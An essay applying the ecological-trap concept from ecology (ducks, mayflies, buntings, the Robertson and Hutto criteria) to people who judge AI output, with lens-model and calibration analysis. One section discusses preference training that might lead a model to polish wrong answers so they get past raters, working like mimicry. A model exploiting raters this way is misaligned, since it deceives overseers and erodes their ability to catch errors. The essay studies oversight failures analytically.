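# Ecological traps in human oversight of AI

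## Ecological traps in animals and how they are shown

An ecological trap is a habitat where animals survive or breed less well than in other habitats within their reach, but which they choose at least as often. Ecologists explain such choices by their timing. A bird has to settle before it can know how many of its young will live, so it relies on a cue, which is an observable feature, such as the density of shrubs, that indicates how safe a nest will be. If people alter the landscape so that dense shrubs no longer indicate safe nests, the bird may still follow the cue and settle where its nest fails.

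People who judge the output of AI face a similar problem. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes answers to what users type. An overseer is a person who decides whether to accept, check or reject an answer, such as an ordinary user, a professional reviewer or a paid rater. Overseers often have to decide before anyone knows whether the answer is correct, using only what they can see immediately, such as its fluency, confidence and references. It is an empirical question whether these features still go with correctness, and whether overseers follow them when they do not. Ecologists have argued for decades about what evidence such claims require.

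### Origins of the idea

The earliest case is Dwernychuk and Boag's (1972) three-year study of ducks that nested among gulls on islands in Miquelon Lake, Alberta. The gulls kept other egg-eating birds away, and the researchers estimated that over 90 per cent of the eggs would have hatched if they had not disturbed the ducks by trapping and handling them. But ducklings died, mostly in their first week. More died where there were more gulls, and survival fell to zero as the colony approached 500 pairs. A duck that chose an island because its eggs would be safe there would have been right about the eggs but would still have lost its ducklings.

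The second case came from forest edges. In *An Ecological Analysis of Forest Edge Suitability for Avian Populations*, Gates (1976) recorded where 21 species of songbird nested around the boundary between field and forest in Michigan, and how many of their young fledged. In 1978 Gates and Gysel reported that nests were densest near edges made by people, where predators also took the most nests. According to Weidinger (2000), they proposed that the dense vegetation of an abrupt edge has the structural cues that birds use to recognise nest sites and food, so birds settle there in large numbers, and the crowding may then increase predation. Other results soon contradicted the hypothesis. Paton (1994) cited two studies that found no drop in the success of artificial nests near edges, and judged the data equivocal.

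In *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002) extended the idea beyond habitat. Animals also use cues to decide what to eat, whom to mate with and when to migrate, and any of these cues can stop leading to a good outcome after a sudden change. They called all such cases evolutionary traps, with ecological traps being those that concern habitat. In *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, Robertson and Hutto (2006) describe an evolutionary trap for sea turtles. Hatchlings leave the nest at night and head for the light of the open horizon, which normally leads them to the sea. Lamps on beachfront buildings can send them inland instead, where they are unlikely to survive.

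Misleading cues can also cause the opposite error. According to the review *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, animals sometimes neglect good habitat or avoid safe places that look dangerous. This harms them too, but only the overuse of poor habitat is an ecological trap.

Not every poor habitat is a trap. Ecologists call a habitat a "sink" if deaths exceed births there, so that the local population lasts only because newcomers keep arriving. Animals may live in a sink because stronger rivals have taken the better habitat. Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, distinguish the two by preference, and consider a sink comparable to a trap when animals prefer it to other patches. Robertson and Hutto make the same distinction and define a trap by the behaviour of individuals, regardless of the effect on population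 size, although some earlier definitions had required a trap to reduce the population.

### How a trap forms

Robertson and Hutto describe each habitat by its attractiveness, which is how likely an animal is to settle there given the cues, and its suitability, which is how well animals survive and reproduce after settling. A trap arises when a change causes attractiveness to no longer match suitability. This can happen in three ways: the cues become more attractive while suitability stays the same, suitability falls while the cues stay the same, or the cues become more attractive and suitability falls together.

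Suppose a bird chooses where to settle by the density of shrubs, and a restoration programme plants shrubs on poor ground. If the planting makes the poor ground as shrubby as good habitat nearby, the bird cannot tell the two apart and is equally likely to settle in either. This is an equal-preference trap. If the poor ground ends up with more shrubs than the good habitat, the bird prefers the poor ground. This is a severe trap, and researchers in animal behaviour call the exaggerated cue a supernormal stimulus.

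Suppose an insect-eating bird chooses where to settle by looking for fresh green leaves, and foresters spray part of a wood with insecticide. The leaves look the same, but the sprayed part will have little food later in the season. Birds settle in both parts equally, so the sprayed part is an equal-preference trap. If the spray also makes the leaves glisten and look fresher than normal, the birds go to the sprayed part first, and the trap is severe. Severe traps probably do more damage to a population because they draw animals away from good habitat.

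In the spraying example, habitat quality falls while the cue stays the same. This creates only an equal-preference trap, because the alternative is an unsprayed stretch of the same wood. The result can be worse when the alternative is a different kind of habitat. Fletcher, Orrock and Robertson (2012), in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps*, simulated migratory birds in a landscape with two habitats. The population could grow by about 7 per cent a year in the better habitat and about 2 per cent in the other. The researchers then degraded the better habitat until the population there shrank, but left the birds' preference for it unchanged. The trap was severe because the birds now preferred the worse habitat, even though no cue had changed.

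Fletcher and colleagues compared this with a second kind of change, in which previously unusable land came to resemble good habitat. Both simulations had the same amount and quality of trap habitat. Populations died out more often when existing habitat had deteriorated, partly because that change also removes the best habitat from the landscape, whereas adding a look-alike leaves it intact. Many simulated populations survived because natural selection shifted their preferences in time.

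### What a study has to show

Robertson and Hutto derived three criteria from their model, and a study must meet all three to show an ecological trap. The second and third criteria refer to fitness, which is an animal's success in surviving and leaving offspring.

1. Individuals prefer one habitat to another, or prefer both equally.
2. A reasonable measure of fitness differs between the habitats.
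3. Fitness is lower in the preferred habitat, or in one of two equally preferred habitats, than in others that were available.

Preference is the hard part. It means the likelihood that an animal picks an option when the alternatives are also on offer, and this is not the same as where animals live. The model of Fletcher and colleagues shows why. Let *g* be the probability that a bird would choose good habitat if both kinds were equally available, and let *A* be the share of the available habitat that is good. The probability that the bird settles in good habitat is then

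*Ag* / (*Ag* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *g*)).

If birds strongly prefer good habitat (*g* = 0.8) but only a tenth of the habitat is good, the proportion that settle in good habitat is, by the formula, 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. More than two thirds of the birds end up in poor habitat, even though they all prefer good habitat.

Counting animals per hectare corrects for the amount of each habitat but not for competition. Dominant individuals may hold large territories on the best ground and crowd the rest together elsewhere, so that density is highest where no animal would settle by choice. Robertson and Hutto therefore reject density as a measure of preference and list five better ones. Migratory animals colonise their breeding grounds afresh each year, so the habitat that fills first is probably the preferred one. Preferred habitat should also hold a disproportionate share of dominant individuals.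 Its occupants should return each year, while animals from elsewhere move in when a place becomes vacant. The number of animals in it should stay steady, while numbers in less favoured habitat vary with the total population. Researchers can also run an experiment that offers animals a choice of habitats side by side. Each of the four field measures can mislead, for example because early arrivals may simply be a different age class, so agreement among several is stronger evidence than any one alone.

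The fitness criteria are also hard to apply because it is unclear how long a study should measure fitness. If Dwernychuk and Boag had recorded only hatching, the gull islands would have looked like excellent habitat. A short study can also make the opposite error, since an animal that loses one season's young at a site may still benefit from the site over its lifetime. Robertson and Hutto do not require a full life history, but a study should at least show harm in one stage or period of the animal's life.

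### Mayflies, dragonflies, buntings and longspurs

Insects that breed in water are the clearest cases. Many of them find ponds by horizontally polarised light, whose waves vibrate mainly in the horizontal plane, as they do after reflecting off water. Smooth, dark artificial surfaces polarise light more strongly than water does. Natural water bodies polarise 30 to 70 per cent of the light they reflect, and man-made objects commonly polarise 80 to 99 per cent, according to Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*.

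Kriska and colleagues showed in field experiments in 1998 that some kinds of asphalt can attract mayflies much more than the surface of a stream or pond does. Mayflies lay their eggs on the road, where none can hatch, so the fitness criteria can be checked without fine measurement. The mayflies are responding to polarised light, and asphalt is a new surface that gives off an exaggerated version of this cue, while the water nearby is as good as ever. Robertson and Hutto therefore class asphalt as a severe trap that arose through a change in the cue alone.

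Dragonflies and damselflies respond to oil in the same way. During the Gulf War, broken pipelines left lakes of crude oil, and Horváth and colleagues found in 1998 that dragonflies prefer crude and waste oil even when suitable water is nearby. Insects that land on the oil get stuck and die. This is also a severe trap with a supernormal cue.

The indigo bunting, a North American songbird, provides another example at forest edges, this time with a measure of preference. Buntings historically nested in clearings opened by natural disturbance, which held relatively few predators. Weldon and Haddad (2005) studied patches cut experimentally into forest, some with convoluted outlines that gave them far more edge. Older males held territories in the edge-rich patches and returned to them more faithfully each year, which are both signs of preference. Birds that nested closer to edges, or in patches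 with more edge, raised fewer young, presumably because cut edges attract nest predators as well as buntings. The trap is severe because the cutting both strengthened the cue that attracts buntings and lowered the quality of the habitat.

An ecological trap can exist even when animals find the worse habitat no more attractive than the better one. Lloyd and Martin (2005) compared chestnut-collared longspurs, a grassland bird, in native prairie and in fields dominated by a single introduced plant. Males arrived and females began to lay at about the same dates in both habitats. In the exotic vegetation, however, predators destroyed more nests, and the nestlings gained weight more slowly, took longer to fledge and weighed less when they did. Whatever cue the longspurs use to choose a habitat did not reflect this difference in quality. Robertson and Hutto class the exotic fields as an equal-preference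 trap, because their quality fell while they ended up as attractive as native habitat.

The longspur evidence is weaker than the rest. The study had no replicate plots, and it inferred equal preference from finding no significant difference in dates, which a small or noisy sample can also produce. The case also does not extend to introduced plants in general. Stinson and Pejchar (2017) reviewed how birds reproduce among such plants and found evidence of a trap in 39 per cent of the articles that had looked for one. Only 15 per cent of the effects on reproduction that they collected were statistically significant, though among these, harmful effects outnumbered beneficial ones three to one.

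### The state of the evidence in 2006

In *When good animals love bad habitats*, Battin (2004) concluded from studies almost entirely of birds that ecological traps may be relatively common in rapidly changing landscapes. Two years later, Robertson and Hutto reviewed 45 papers that either claimed to have found a trap or had been cited by others as showing one, and few met their three criteria.

| Requirement | Papers, out of 45 |
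|---|---|
| At least one reasonable measure of preference | 8 |
| All three criteria met | 5 |
| All three criteria met, with replicated plots or trials | 3 |

The studies of mayflies, dragonflies and buntings are strong, while the longspur study and Remeš (2003) are weaker. Remeš found that blackcaps returning in spring settled in plantations of black locust, an introduced tree, before they settled in natural floodplain forest, and then lost more nests to predators in the plantations.

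Most papers failed to show that animals preferred the habitat. Eighteen used density to measure preference, and six inferred it from animals using a habitat more than its extent would predict. Five relied on artificial nests, which cannot reveal a preference because no bird has chosen the spot. Artificial nests are also a doubtful guide to how real nests fare, which weakens the early results against Gates and Gysel as much as those in their favour.

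Both founding papers fail the criteria for showing a trap. Dwernychuk and Boag did not measure preference, and Gates and Gysel had only density as evidence of it. The ducks and the edge-nesting songbirds may well have been in traps, but neither study ruled out that the birds had nowhere better to go. Robertson and Hutto add that many of the 45 papers were never designed as tests, so failing a criterion does not mean the research was poor.

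Some papers showed a preference but no resulting harm. Pöysä and colleagues (1999) ran a proper choice experiment with goldeneye ducks and found that they preferred nest sites near the shore and the forest edge but suffered no detectable loss from it. A strong response to a cue is not a trap without measured harm. Robertson and Hutto concluded that ecological traps are rare, hard to detect, or both. Their count cannot determine which, because a study that doesn't measure preference can neither establish nor rule out a trap.

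### Later reviews and experiments

A decade later, Hale and Swearer (2016) reviewed the field again in *Ecological traps*, examining, among other questions, how traps affect populations and whether the methods were sound. Researchers had mostly compared a few habitat patches close together. Such a design can show that animals choose badly between two plots, but it provides little evidence about whether the error matters across a region, the scale at which conservation has to work.

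Simulations have filled some of that gap. Hale, Treml and Swearer simulated 2,688 pairs of landscapes, with traps in one landscape of each pair and none in the other. Traps nearly always did harm, though they were beneficial in a few runs. In the median case they lowered the growth rate of the linked populations by about 45 per cent. The damage was greatest where traps made up much of the habitat, reduced fitness sharply and attracted animals strongly. These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions and may not match real landscapes. Hale and colleagues also suggest that the animals likely to choose traps are those in poor condition or short of time, which become less choosy, and those that depend on a single cue. An animal that checks several cues chooses wrongly only if several of them are misleading at once.

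How animals weigh one cue against another is still poorly understood. In *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation*, Robertson and Chalfoun (2016) identified the sensory and cognitive mechanisms as a main gap in knowledge. Sandoval-Granillo and colleagues, including Robertson, studied this question in dragonflies and damselflies in western Mexico. They placed four trays beside natural water at each of 20 sites. Two trays were dark green and reflected strongly polarised light, and two were shiny steel and reflected weakly polarised light. One tray of each type held water. If the insects chose by polarised light alone, they should have favoured the green trays, whether wet or dry.

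Most species ignored the trays. Of the four species that made most of the visits, two dragonfly species showed no preference among the surfaces. One damselfly species showed a borderline significant preference for the green trays, and perched for minutes at a time on dry metal that averaged 42 °C. The researchers also expected insects from places with more artificial polarised light, which they estimated by counting cars, to be warier of the trays, but found no clear evidence of this.

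The experiment recorded only 136 insects, all but six of them male, with real water half a metre away, and it did not follow their survival or breeding. It does not overturn the finding about oil, but it shows that a surface with the right optical properties is not a trap for every species that flies past, even within a group known for this kind of error.

*An overview of ecological traps in marine ecosystems* (Swearer, Morris and colleagues) notes that few researchers have looked for traps in the sea. *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* (Boström‐Einarsson, Bonin and colleagues, 2025) comes close to finding one. The researchers surveyed 379 coral colonies in Papua New Guinea during an outbreak of coral-eating starfish. They studied the damselfish *Pomacentrus moluccensis*, a small reef fish that normally lives on live coral and whose young use the presence of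 adults as a cue for where to settle. Where more than half of the surrounding colonies had died, adults began to occupy dead ones. This was probably a sensible move for them, because the surviving corals had become so crowded. Juveniles then appeared on dead coral too, mostly where an adult was already living, even though live coral remained nearby.

Boström‐Einarsson and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect and say that it meets some but not all of the criteria for an ecological trap. Earlier work had linked dead coral to lower survival in this species, and adult numbers on the surveyed reefs fell by 54 per cent within a year, but the team did not measure how the juveniles on dead coral fared. The evidence of preference is also incomplete. In the field, juveniles used dead coral with adults more than its availability would predict, but Robertson and Hutto had rejected this kind of inference.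 In the team's 100 choice trials in underwater cages, juveniles left a crowded live coral for an emptier one once the crowding became extreme, with no significant difference between live and dead alternatives. However, every coral in the cages had resident fish, so no juvenile had to choose between a dead coral with adults and a live coral without them.

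## What would count as a trap for a human overseer

Robertson and Hutto's criteria apply to overseers with three substitutions. Preference becomes what an overseer accepts when other options are available. Fitness becomes correctness, or the harm that a correct decision avoids. The alternative habitats become the overseer's other options, which are to check the answer, to reject it and solve the problem unaided, or to consult another source. An overseer is in a trap if they accept one kind of output at least as readily as a better available option, and do worse as a result.

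Medicine has many such overseers. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes clinicians who increasingly review AI output instead of writing or diagnosing from scratch. A tool flags a possible lung cancer on an X-ray or drafts a message to a patient, and the clinician accepts, rejects or revises the result.

A high acceptance rate does not establish preference, just as a high density of nests does not. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, point out that the rate counts both people who rely on the AI and people who already agreed with it. Better measures record the person's own answer first. One is the switch fraction, or how often people drop their initial answer and adopt the AI's. For numerical estimates, the weight of advice measures what fraction of the way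 people move towards the AI's figure. Someone who first estimates 100, sees the AI's estimate of 200 and settles on 160 has given the advice a weight of 0.6.

Even these measures can mislead when people have no real choice. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) note in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* that behaviour that looks like trust may come from time pressure or social conformity. A reviewer who approves answers unread to meet a quota gets a bad outcome but is not in a trap, because the quota forced the choice, much as stronger rivals can force an animal onto poor ground.

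Correctness is easier to measure than an animal's lifetime success, but only where a right answer exists. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that people also defer to language models on life choices and ethical judgments, which have no agreed standard of correctness. A trap would be very hard to demonstrate in those cases. The period of measurement also matters. AHRQ warns that a radiologist who reads images with AI may gradually lose skill at reading them without it. A study of today's accuracy could miss that loss, just as a count of hatched eggs missed the ducklings that died afterward.

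Unlike an animal in an ecological trap, an overseer may not bear the loss. A bird that nests in a bad site loses its own young, but a paid rater who approves a wrong answer still gets paid, and the harm falls on whoever uses the answer. The measure of fitness therefore has to be success at the task, not the overseer's welfare.

### The argument in five premises

The argument that overseers are in a trap runs as follows.

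1. Overseers rely on a cue, C, to judge whether an output is correct.
2. C once tracked reliability, meaning that outputs with C were more often correct.
3. C no longer tracks reliability.
4. Because they still rely on C, overseers accept worse output when something better was available.
5. They do not adjust in time to prevent the harm.

Robertson and Hutto's criteria correspond to the premise about accepting worse output. The criteria do not include a cue's history. Robertson and Hutto consider recent change the most likely cause of a trap, but not a necessary one. History matters for the wider class of evolutionary traps, in which a formerly reliable cue leads to a bad outcome. It also helps explain why anyone would follow a bad cue. National Geographic (2013) reported scientists' prediction that traps are more likely to work the more they resemble a cue that animals relied on in the past,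 especially a reliable one.

For AI output, the claim that C once tracked reliability could refer to human writing or to earlier AI systems. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, refers to humans. A person who speaks fluently on a complex subject usually has organised knowledge of it, because such speech takes effort, whereas a language model produces fluent text whether or not the content is true. On this account, the change was that language models began producing text as well as people. Someone could instead argue that fluency tracked correctness in earlier AI systems and stopped doing so in later ones. Testing Maynard's version would require comparing human and machine text, while testing the alternative would require comparing successive models. Maynard's paper sets out a hypothesis and tests neither version.

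How soon counts as "in time" depends on the harm. An overseer who accepts a few bad drafts and then becomes warier has escaped the trap with little harm, but one who approves a fatal dose learns too late to prevent the death. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* draws the same distinction between traps that animals meet repeatedly and those that give an individual no opportunity to learn, such as when it spawns only once.

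### The lens model

The argument separates the quality of a cue from people's use of it. Psychologists can measure both with a standard method called the lens model. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, credit the idea to Fritz Heider, whose colleague Egon Brunswik developed it into a tool for quantitative research.

The model places cues between the thing being judged and the person's judgment, like a lens between an object and an eye. Cue validity, which Brunswik's followers call ecological validity, is how strongly a cue is related to the thing being judged. Cue reliance, which they call cue utilization, is how strongly the cue is related to the judgment. Achievement is the correlation between the judgment and the truth.

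Kaufmann and colleagues illustrate the method with a 1955 study by Hammond. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47. Hammond also had each cue's correlation with the IQ scores and with the clinicians' estimates, which made it possible to tell whether an error came from weak cues or from poor use of them. In a passage Kaufmann and colleagues quote, Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, attributed most error to undependable cues.

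The lens model equation breaks achievement into parts. In its simplest form, which assumes that people pick up nothing beyond the listed cues and combine them by adding weighted values, it is

achievement = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ.

*G*, called matching, is the correlation between the best prediction from the cues and the prediction the person's own weights give. *R*ₑ is how well ideally weighted cues predict the truth, and *R*ₛ is how consistently the person applies their own weights.

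A constructed example shows how a trap changes these quantities. Suppose that two unrelated cues, polish and internal consistency, predict the accuracy of an answer with standardized weights of 0.6 and 0.3, and that an overseer applies the same weights with perfect consistency. *G* is then 1, *R*ₑ is 0.67 and achievement is 0.67. If polish stops predicting accuracy and the overseer changes nothing, *G* drops to 0.45, *R*ₑ to 0.30 and achievement to 0.13. If instead the weight of polish becomes −0.6, so that polished answers tend to be less accurate, *G* is −0.60 and achievement is −0.40. But *R*ₑ is back at 0.67 because the cues are as informative as they were at the start, and an overseer who learned to reverse the weight on polish would judge as well as before.

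People usually weight cues better than the trap argument might suggest. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 task environments in 78 studies dated 1954 to 2006. Mean matching was 0.81, and mean achievement was 0.55. Matching was unrelated to how predictable the environment was, but it was lower when there were more than three cues. These results count against assuming that overseers follow poor cues. They do not establish what happens after the environment changes, because the equation gives each environment a single set of weights and the studies predate language models.

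Schlicker and colleagues have adapted the lens model to AI systems, and they also distinguish whether a valid cue is available from whether the person notices it. For example, details of the data behind a system might be a good guide to its quality, but few users will see them if they sit behind an inconspicuous link. They also give an example of a cue that people rely on heavily but that has little validity. Human-like features can increase people's trust in a system, but a developer can add them to any system, however well it works.

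### Calibration and discrimination

An overseer's confidence can be wrong because of poor calibration or poor discrimination. Calibration is how closely the overseer's confidence matches the actual rate of being right. If an overseer is well calibrated, 80 per cent of the answers they consider 80 per cent likely to be correct are correct. Discrimination is the ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

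Researchers often summarise calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort judgments into groups by stated confidence, take the gap in each group between average confidence and the proportion correct, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

expected calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |proportion correctᵢ − average confidenceᵢ|,

where *n*ᵢ is the number of judgments in group *i* and *N* is the total. A common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

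Suppose 70 per cent of a system's answers are correct. An overseer who is 70 per cent confident in every answer has a calibration error of zero but cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones. Another overseer, who is 100 per cent confident in every correct answer and 90 per cent confident in every wrong one, tells them apart perfectly despite a calibration error of 0.27. This overseer could avoid every mistake by accepting only the answers they feel certain about.

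Research on trust in automation uses similar terms for a person's trust in a system as a whole. In Lee and See's model, as described in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), "calibration" is the match between trust and a system's real capabilities, and "resolution" is how much trust changes when those capabilities change. An overseer with poor resolution would trust a system almost as much after it deteriorated as before.

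### Valid, empty and reversed cues

The same system can illustrate what happens when a cue loses its validity. Of 1,000 answers, 700 are correct and 300 are wrong, and the overseer can see only whether an answer is polished or plain. At first, 80 per cent of the correct answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones are polished, which makes 560 correct and 90 wrong polished answers. Polish is a valid cue at this stage because 86 per cent of polished answers are correct.

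Now suppose that 98 per cent of the system's correct answers are polished, and 97 per cent of its wrong ones. A polished answer is then right 686 times out of 977, or 70 per cent of the time. That is the same as for an answer picked at random, so polish is an empty cue. If polish instead appears in 60 per cent of correct answers and 90 per cent of wrong ones, a polished answer is right only 61 per cent of the time, which makes polish a reversed cue.

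| | Valid cue | Empty cue | Reversed cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that are polished | 80% | 98% | 60% |
| Wrong answers that are polished | 30% | 97% | 90% |
| Polished answers that are correct | 86% | 70% | 61% |
| Plain answers that are correct | 40% | 61% | 90% |
| Discrimination from polish alone | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Calibration error if confidence stays at 86% for polished and 40% for plain answers | 0 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
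| Overall accuracy if the overseer accepts polished answers and replaces plain ones | 77% | 70% | 61% |

The last row assumes that the overseer is right 60 per cent of the time unaided. Accepting every answer would give 70 per cent accuracy. Following polish therefore raises accuracy by seven points when the cue is valid, makes no difference when it is empty and lowers it by nine points when it is reversed. Much of the loss from the reversed cue occurs because the overseer discards the plain answers, which are right 90 per cent of the time.

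Robertson and Blumstein (2019) describe traps in which the most harmful options carry the cues that animals historically associated with the highest rewards. These are the worst animal cases, and the reversed cue is their closest match in human oversight. An overseer who can choose between a polished and a plain answer to the same question is in a severe trap if they prefer the polished one and the plain one is more often correct.

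### Why an empty cue is not enough

Relying on an empty cue does harm only if a better option is available. Polish is a bad reason to accept an answer, but an overseer who accepts polished answers that are right 70 per cent of the time is still better off than one who rejects them and works unaided at 60 per cent accuracy.

Whether a choice is a mistake therefore depends on who makes it. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of a medical system that each of two people would use only if it outperformed them. A novice might find 85 per cent accuracy sufficient, while an expert might require 95 per cent. If the system were 90 per cent accurate, the novice would do better by accepting its output than by working alone, but the expert would do worse.

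The overseer can also check the answer. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and raises the chance of ending up with a correct answer to 95 per cent. While polish still indicates correctness, checking a polished answer adds only nine percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if an error would lose more than about 110 minutes of work. Once polish no longer indicates correctness, the check adds 25 points and is worthwhile if an error would lose more than 40 minutes. If an error would lose between 40 and 110 minutes, skipping the check was the right choice only while polish indicated correctness. An overseer who still skips it is in a trap, even though accepting the answer is better than working unaided.

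To detect a trap, a study has to compare acceptance with the best option that the person could reasonably have taken. Ibrahim and colleagues report that some studies compare the joint accuracy of a person and an AI system with the accuracy of the person alone. In the example with the empty cue, that comparison would show an improvement from 60 per cent to 70, even though the overseer could have reached 95 per cent.

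Equal-preference traps can arise when a system's reliability varies between cases but its results look alike. Schlicker and colleagues imagine a system that classifies skin cancers with 95 per cent accuracy on light skin and 80 per cent on dark skin. If it presents every result in the same way, a doctor may accept both kinds equally readily. That would be an equal-preference trap if a specialist was available who could do better than 80 per cent on dark skin. Like the sprayed wood in Robertson and Hutto's example, the results for dark skin carry the usual cues but have a worse outcome.

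### Automation bias, Goodhart's law and mimicry

Automation bias is a tendency to rely too much on automated systems, which AHRQ associates particularly with time pressure and heavy workloads. AHRQ distinguishes it from automation complacency, in which people monitor a system poorly, especially when it rarely fails. Both terms describe behaviour, whether or not a cue has lost its validity. A clinician who accepts a wrong suggestion from a tool that is usually more accurate than they are may show automation bias without being in a trap. Maynard instead distinguishes automation bias, a failure to verify what people know to be a machine's recommendation, from the effect of conversational AI, which may trigger the judgments people normally make about other people.

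A trap is hard to distinguish from automation bias when the cue is that a computer produced the answer. Calculators gave people good reason to trust a figure on that basis. Suppose an accountant accepts a language model's total for the same reason, although the model is less reliable than the spreadsheet open beside it. This is automation bias because the accountant defers to a computer, and it is also a trap because that cue was once valid and a better source was available.

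Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. It explains one way a cue can lose validity, while the idea of a trap concerns what people do afterwards. Either can occur without the other. Asphalt is a trap for mayflies, but it involves no target because nobody designed it to attract them. If a school coaches its pupils until their test scores mean little, but universities notice and ignore the scores, Goodhart's law applies even though nobody is trapped.

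Preference training, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people prefer, may involve both. If raters reward polish, the model may learn to polish its wrong answers as well as its correct ones. The raters' reliance on polish would then make it an unreliable sign of correctness. Ecological traps do not usually work this way, since a bird's preference for shrubs does not cause anyone to plant them on poor ground.

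In mimicry and dishonest signalling, a signal has its form because it misleads the receiver to the sender's advantage. A cuckoo's egg resembles its host's eggs because hosts throw out eggs that look wrong. Robertson and Hutto observe that the same capacity for error makes both mimicry and traps possible, but a trap does not need a sender that benefits. Ecologists do not always distinguish the two terms. Robertson's *A Cognitive Perspective on Evolutionary Traps* uses "mimicry" for cues that trigger harmful responses under new conditions.

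Maynard calls a model's fluency and helpfulness "honest non-signals" rather than dishonest signals. They are real properties of the model, but they lack the meaning they would have in a person, for whom they take effort. People have learned to discount claims that are easy to make, such as advertising slogans, partly because they can see that the advertiser wants to sell something, whereas a model has no visible motive.

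Robertson and colleagues (2017) discuss evolutionary traps that people set deliberately to control pests. Someone designs the cue and gains from the animal's mistake, as in mimicry, but the animal still follows a formerly reliable cue to its harm. Intent and profit therefore cannot distinguish traps from mimicry, and a company's profit from users' trust does not show that its model's fluency is a dishonest signal. A better test is why the cue has its form. If training favours polish because raters like clear prose, wrong answers become polished as a side effect, which is how many traps arise. But if polish is favoured because it gets wrong answers past the raters, it works like mimicry, as with the cuckoo's egg. A single training run could favour polish for both reasons.

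### Are the cues of overseers too easily learned?

The main objection to the analogy is that overseers did not evolve to trust polished prose or footnotes. Schlaepfer and colleagues described animals as trapped by their "evolutionary responses" to cues, and a mayfly cannot decide to stop responding to polarised light. The cues that overseers use are mostly conventions. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems (2022)* describes a survey by Fogg of 2,500 people, who mentioned a website's "design look" more often than any other feature when judging its credibility. People must have learned their standards for websites, so they can presumably unlearn them.

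However, ecologists also recognise traps that involve learned behaviour. Robertson and Hutto allow for preferences that are "innate or learned", and learning can itself create a trap. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* gives the example of gannets that learned to follow fishing boats and eat the discarded catch, which is easy food for the adults but unsuitable for their chicks.

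Habits can also persist because animals copy one another. *Counter-Culture* (Barrett, Zepeda and colleagues, 2019) uses a simple model in which some individuals work out how to behave for themselves and others copy a random member of the previous generation. Suppose that 80 per cent are copiers and that half of the rest find a behaviour that works. Just after the environment changes, only 10 per cent of the population behaves suitably, because every copier has learned the old behaviour. If nothing else changes, the figure rises to 18 per cent and then 24 per cent over the next two generations. Barrett and colleagues call this lag the "inertia of tradition". A profession that teaches its newcomers which signs of quality to look for could have a similar lag.

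The objection still counts against the premise that overseers do not adjust in time. Maynard accepts that much human vigilance is learned and that people became sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century, so they might also learn to discount an AI system's fluency. How fast they do so is an empirical question and depends on whether they experience the consequences of their choices. The gannets will probably keep following the boats, because every trip ends with a meal and it is the chicks that suffer the harm. Similarly, an overseer who accepts a wrong answer has finished the task and may never learn of the error.

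## Fluent writing, long explanations and displayed reasoning

When people write without AI, good writing is still a sign of good work. But among scientific manuscripts written with AI in 2023 and early 2024, those with more elaborate writing were less likely to be published. Polish is probably almost useless for judging chatbots' answers, because wrong answers read as well as correct ones, though the evidence for this is indirect. Explanations, unlike polish, contain claims that an overseer can check, and in some tasks they help people find errors.

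### Processing fluency

Psychologists use "processing fluency" to mean how easy something feels to take in. A statement is easier to process when people have met it before, when its structure is familiar, or when the text is easier to read. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) reviews evidence that this ease makes people more inclined to believe the statement. In a 1977 experiment, Hasher and colleagues had participants rate the truth of forty statements in one session and forty in a later session, twenty of which were repeats. Participants rated the repeats as more likely to be true. Other researchers found that people believed an aphorism more readily if it rhymed, and a statement such as "Osorno is in Chile" more readily if the text contrasted strongly with its background.

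The effect of repetition on judgments of truth has held up better than the effect of contrast. In two online studies reported in *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2024), participants read high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to judge them true. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* calls the effect of repetition very robust and the results for other kinds of fluency mixed. All these experiments used short, isolated statements, so they are only a rough guide to how people judge a page of argument.

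Whether it is sensible to rely on fluency is a separate question, which Reber and Unkelbach answer with Bayes' theorem:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) P(true) / [P(fluent | true) P(true) + P(fluent | false) P(false)].

Reber and Unkelbach consider only statements that a person has already met, and assume that this exposure makes true and false statements equally fluent. The fluency terms in Bayes' theorem then cancel, so P(true | fluent) = P(true). If most of the statements people meet are true, a fluent statement is more likely to be true than false, and Reber and Unkelbach conclude that people are justified in using fluency as a cue. In their example, 90 per cent of fluent statements are true, and a person judges 60 per cent of fluent statements to be true, regardless of which ones actually are. The person is right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58 per cent of the time, which is better than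 chance.

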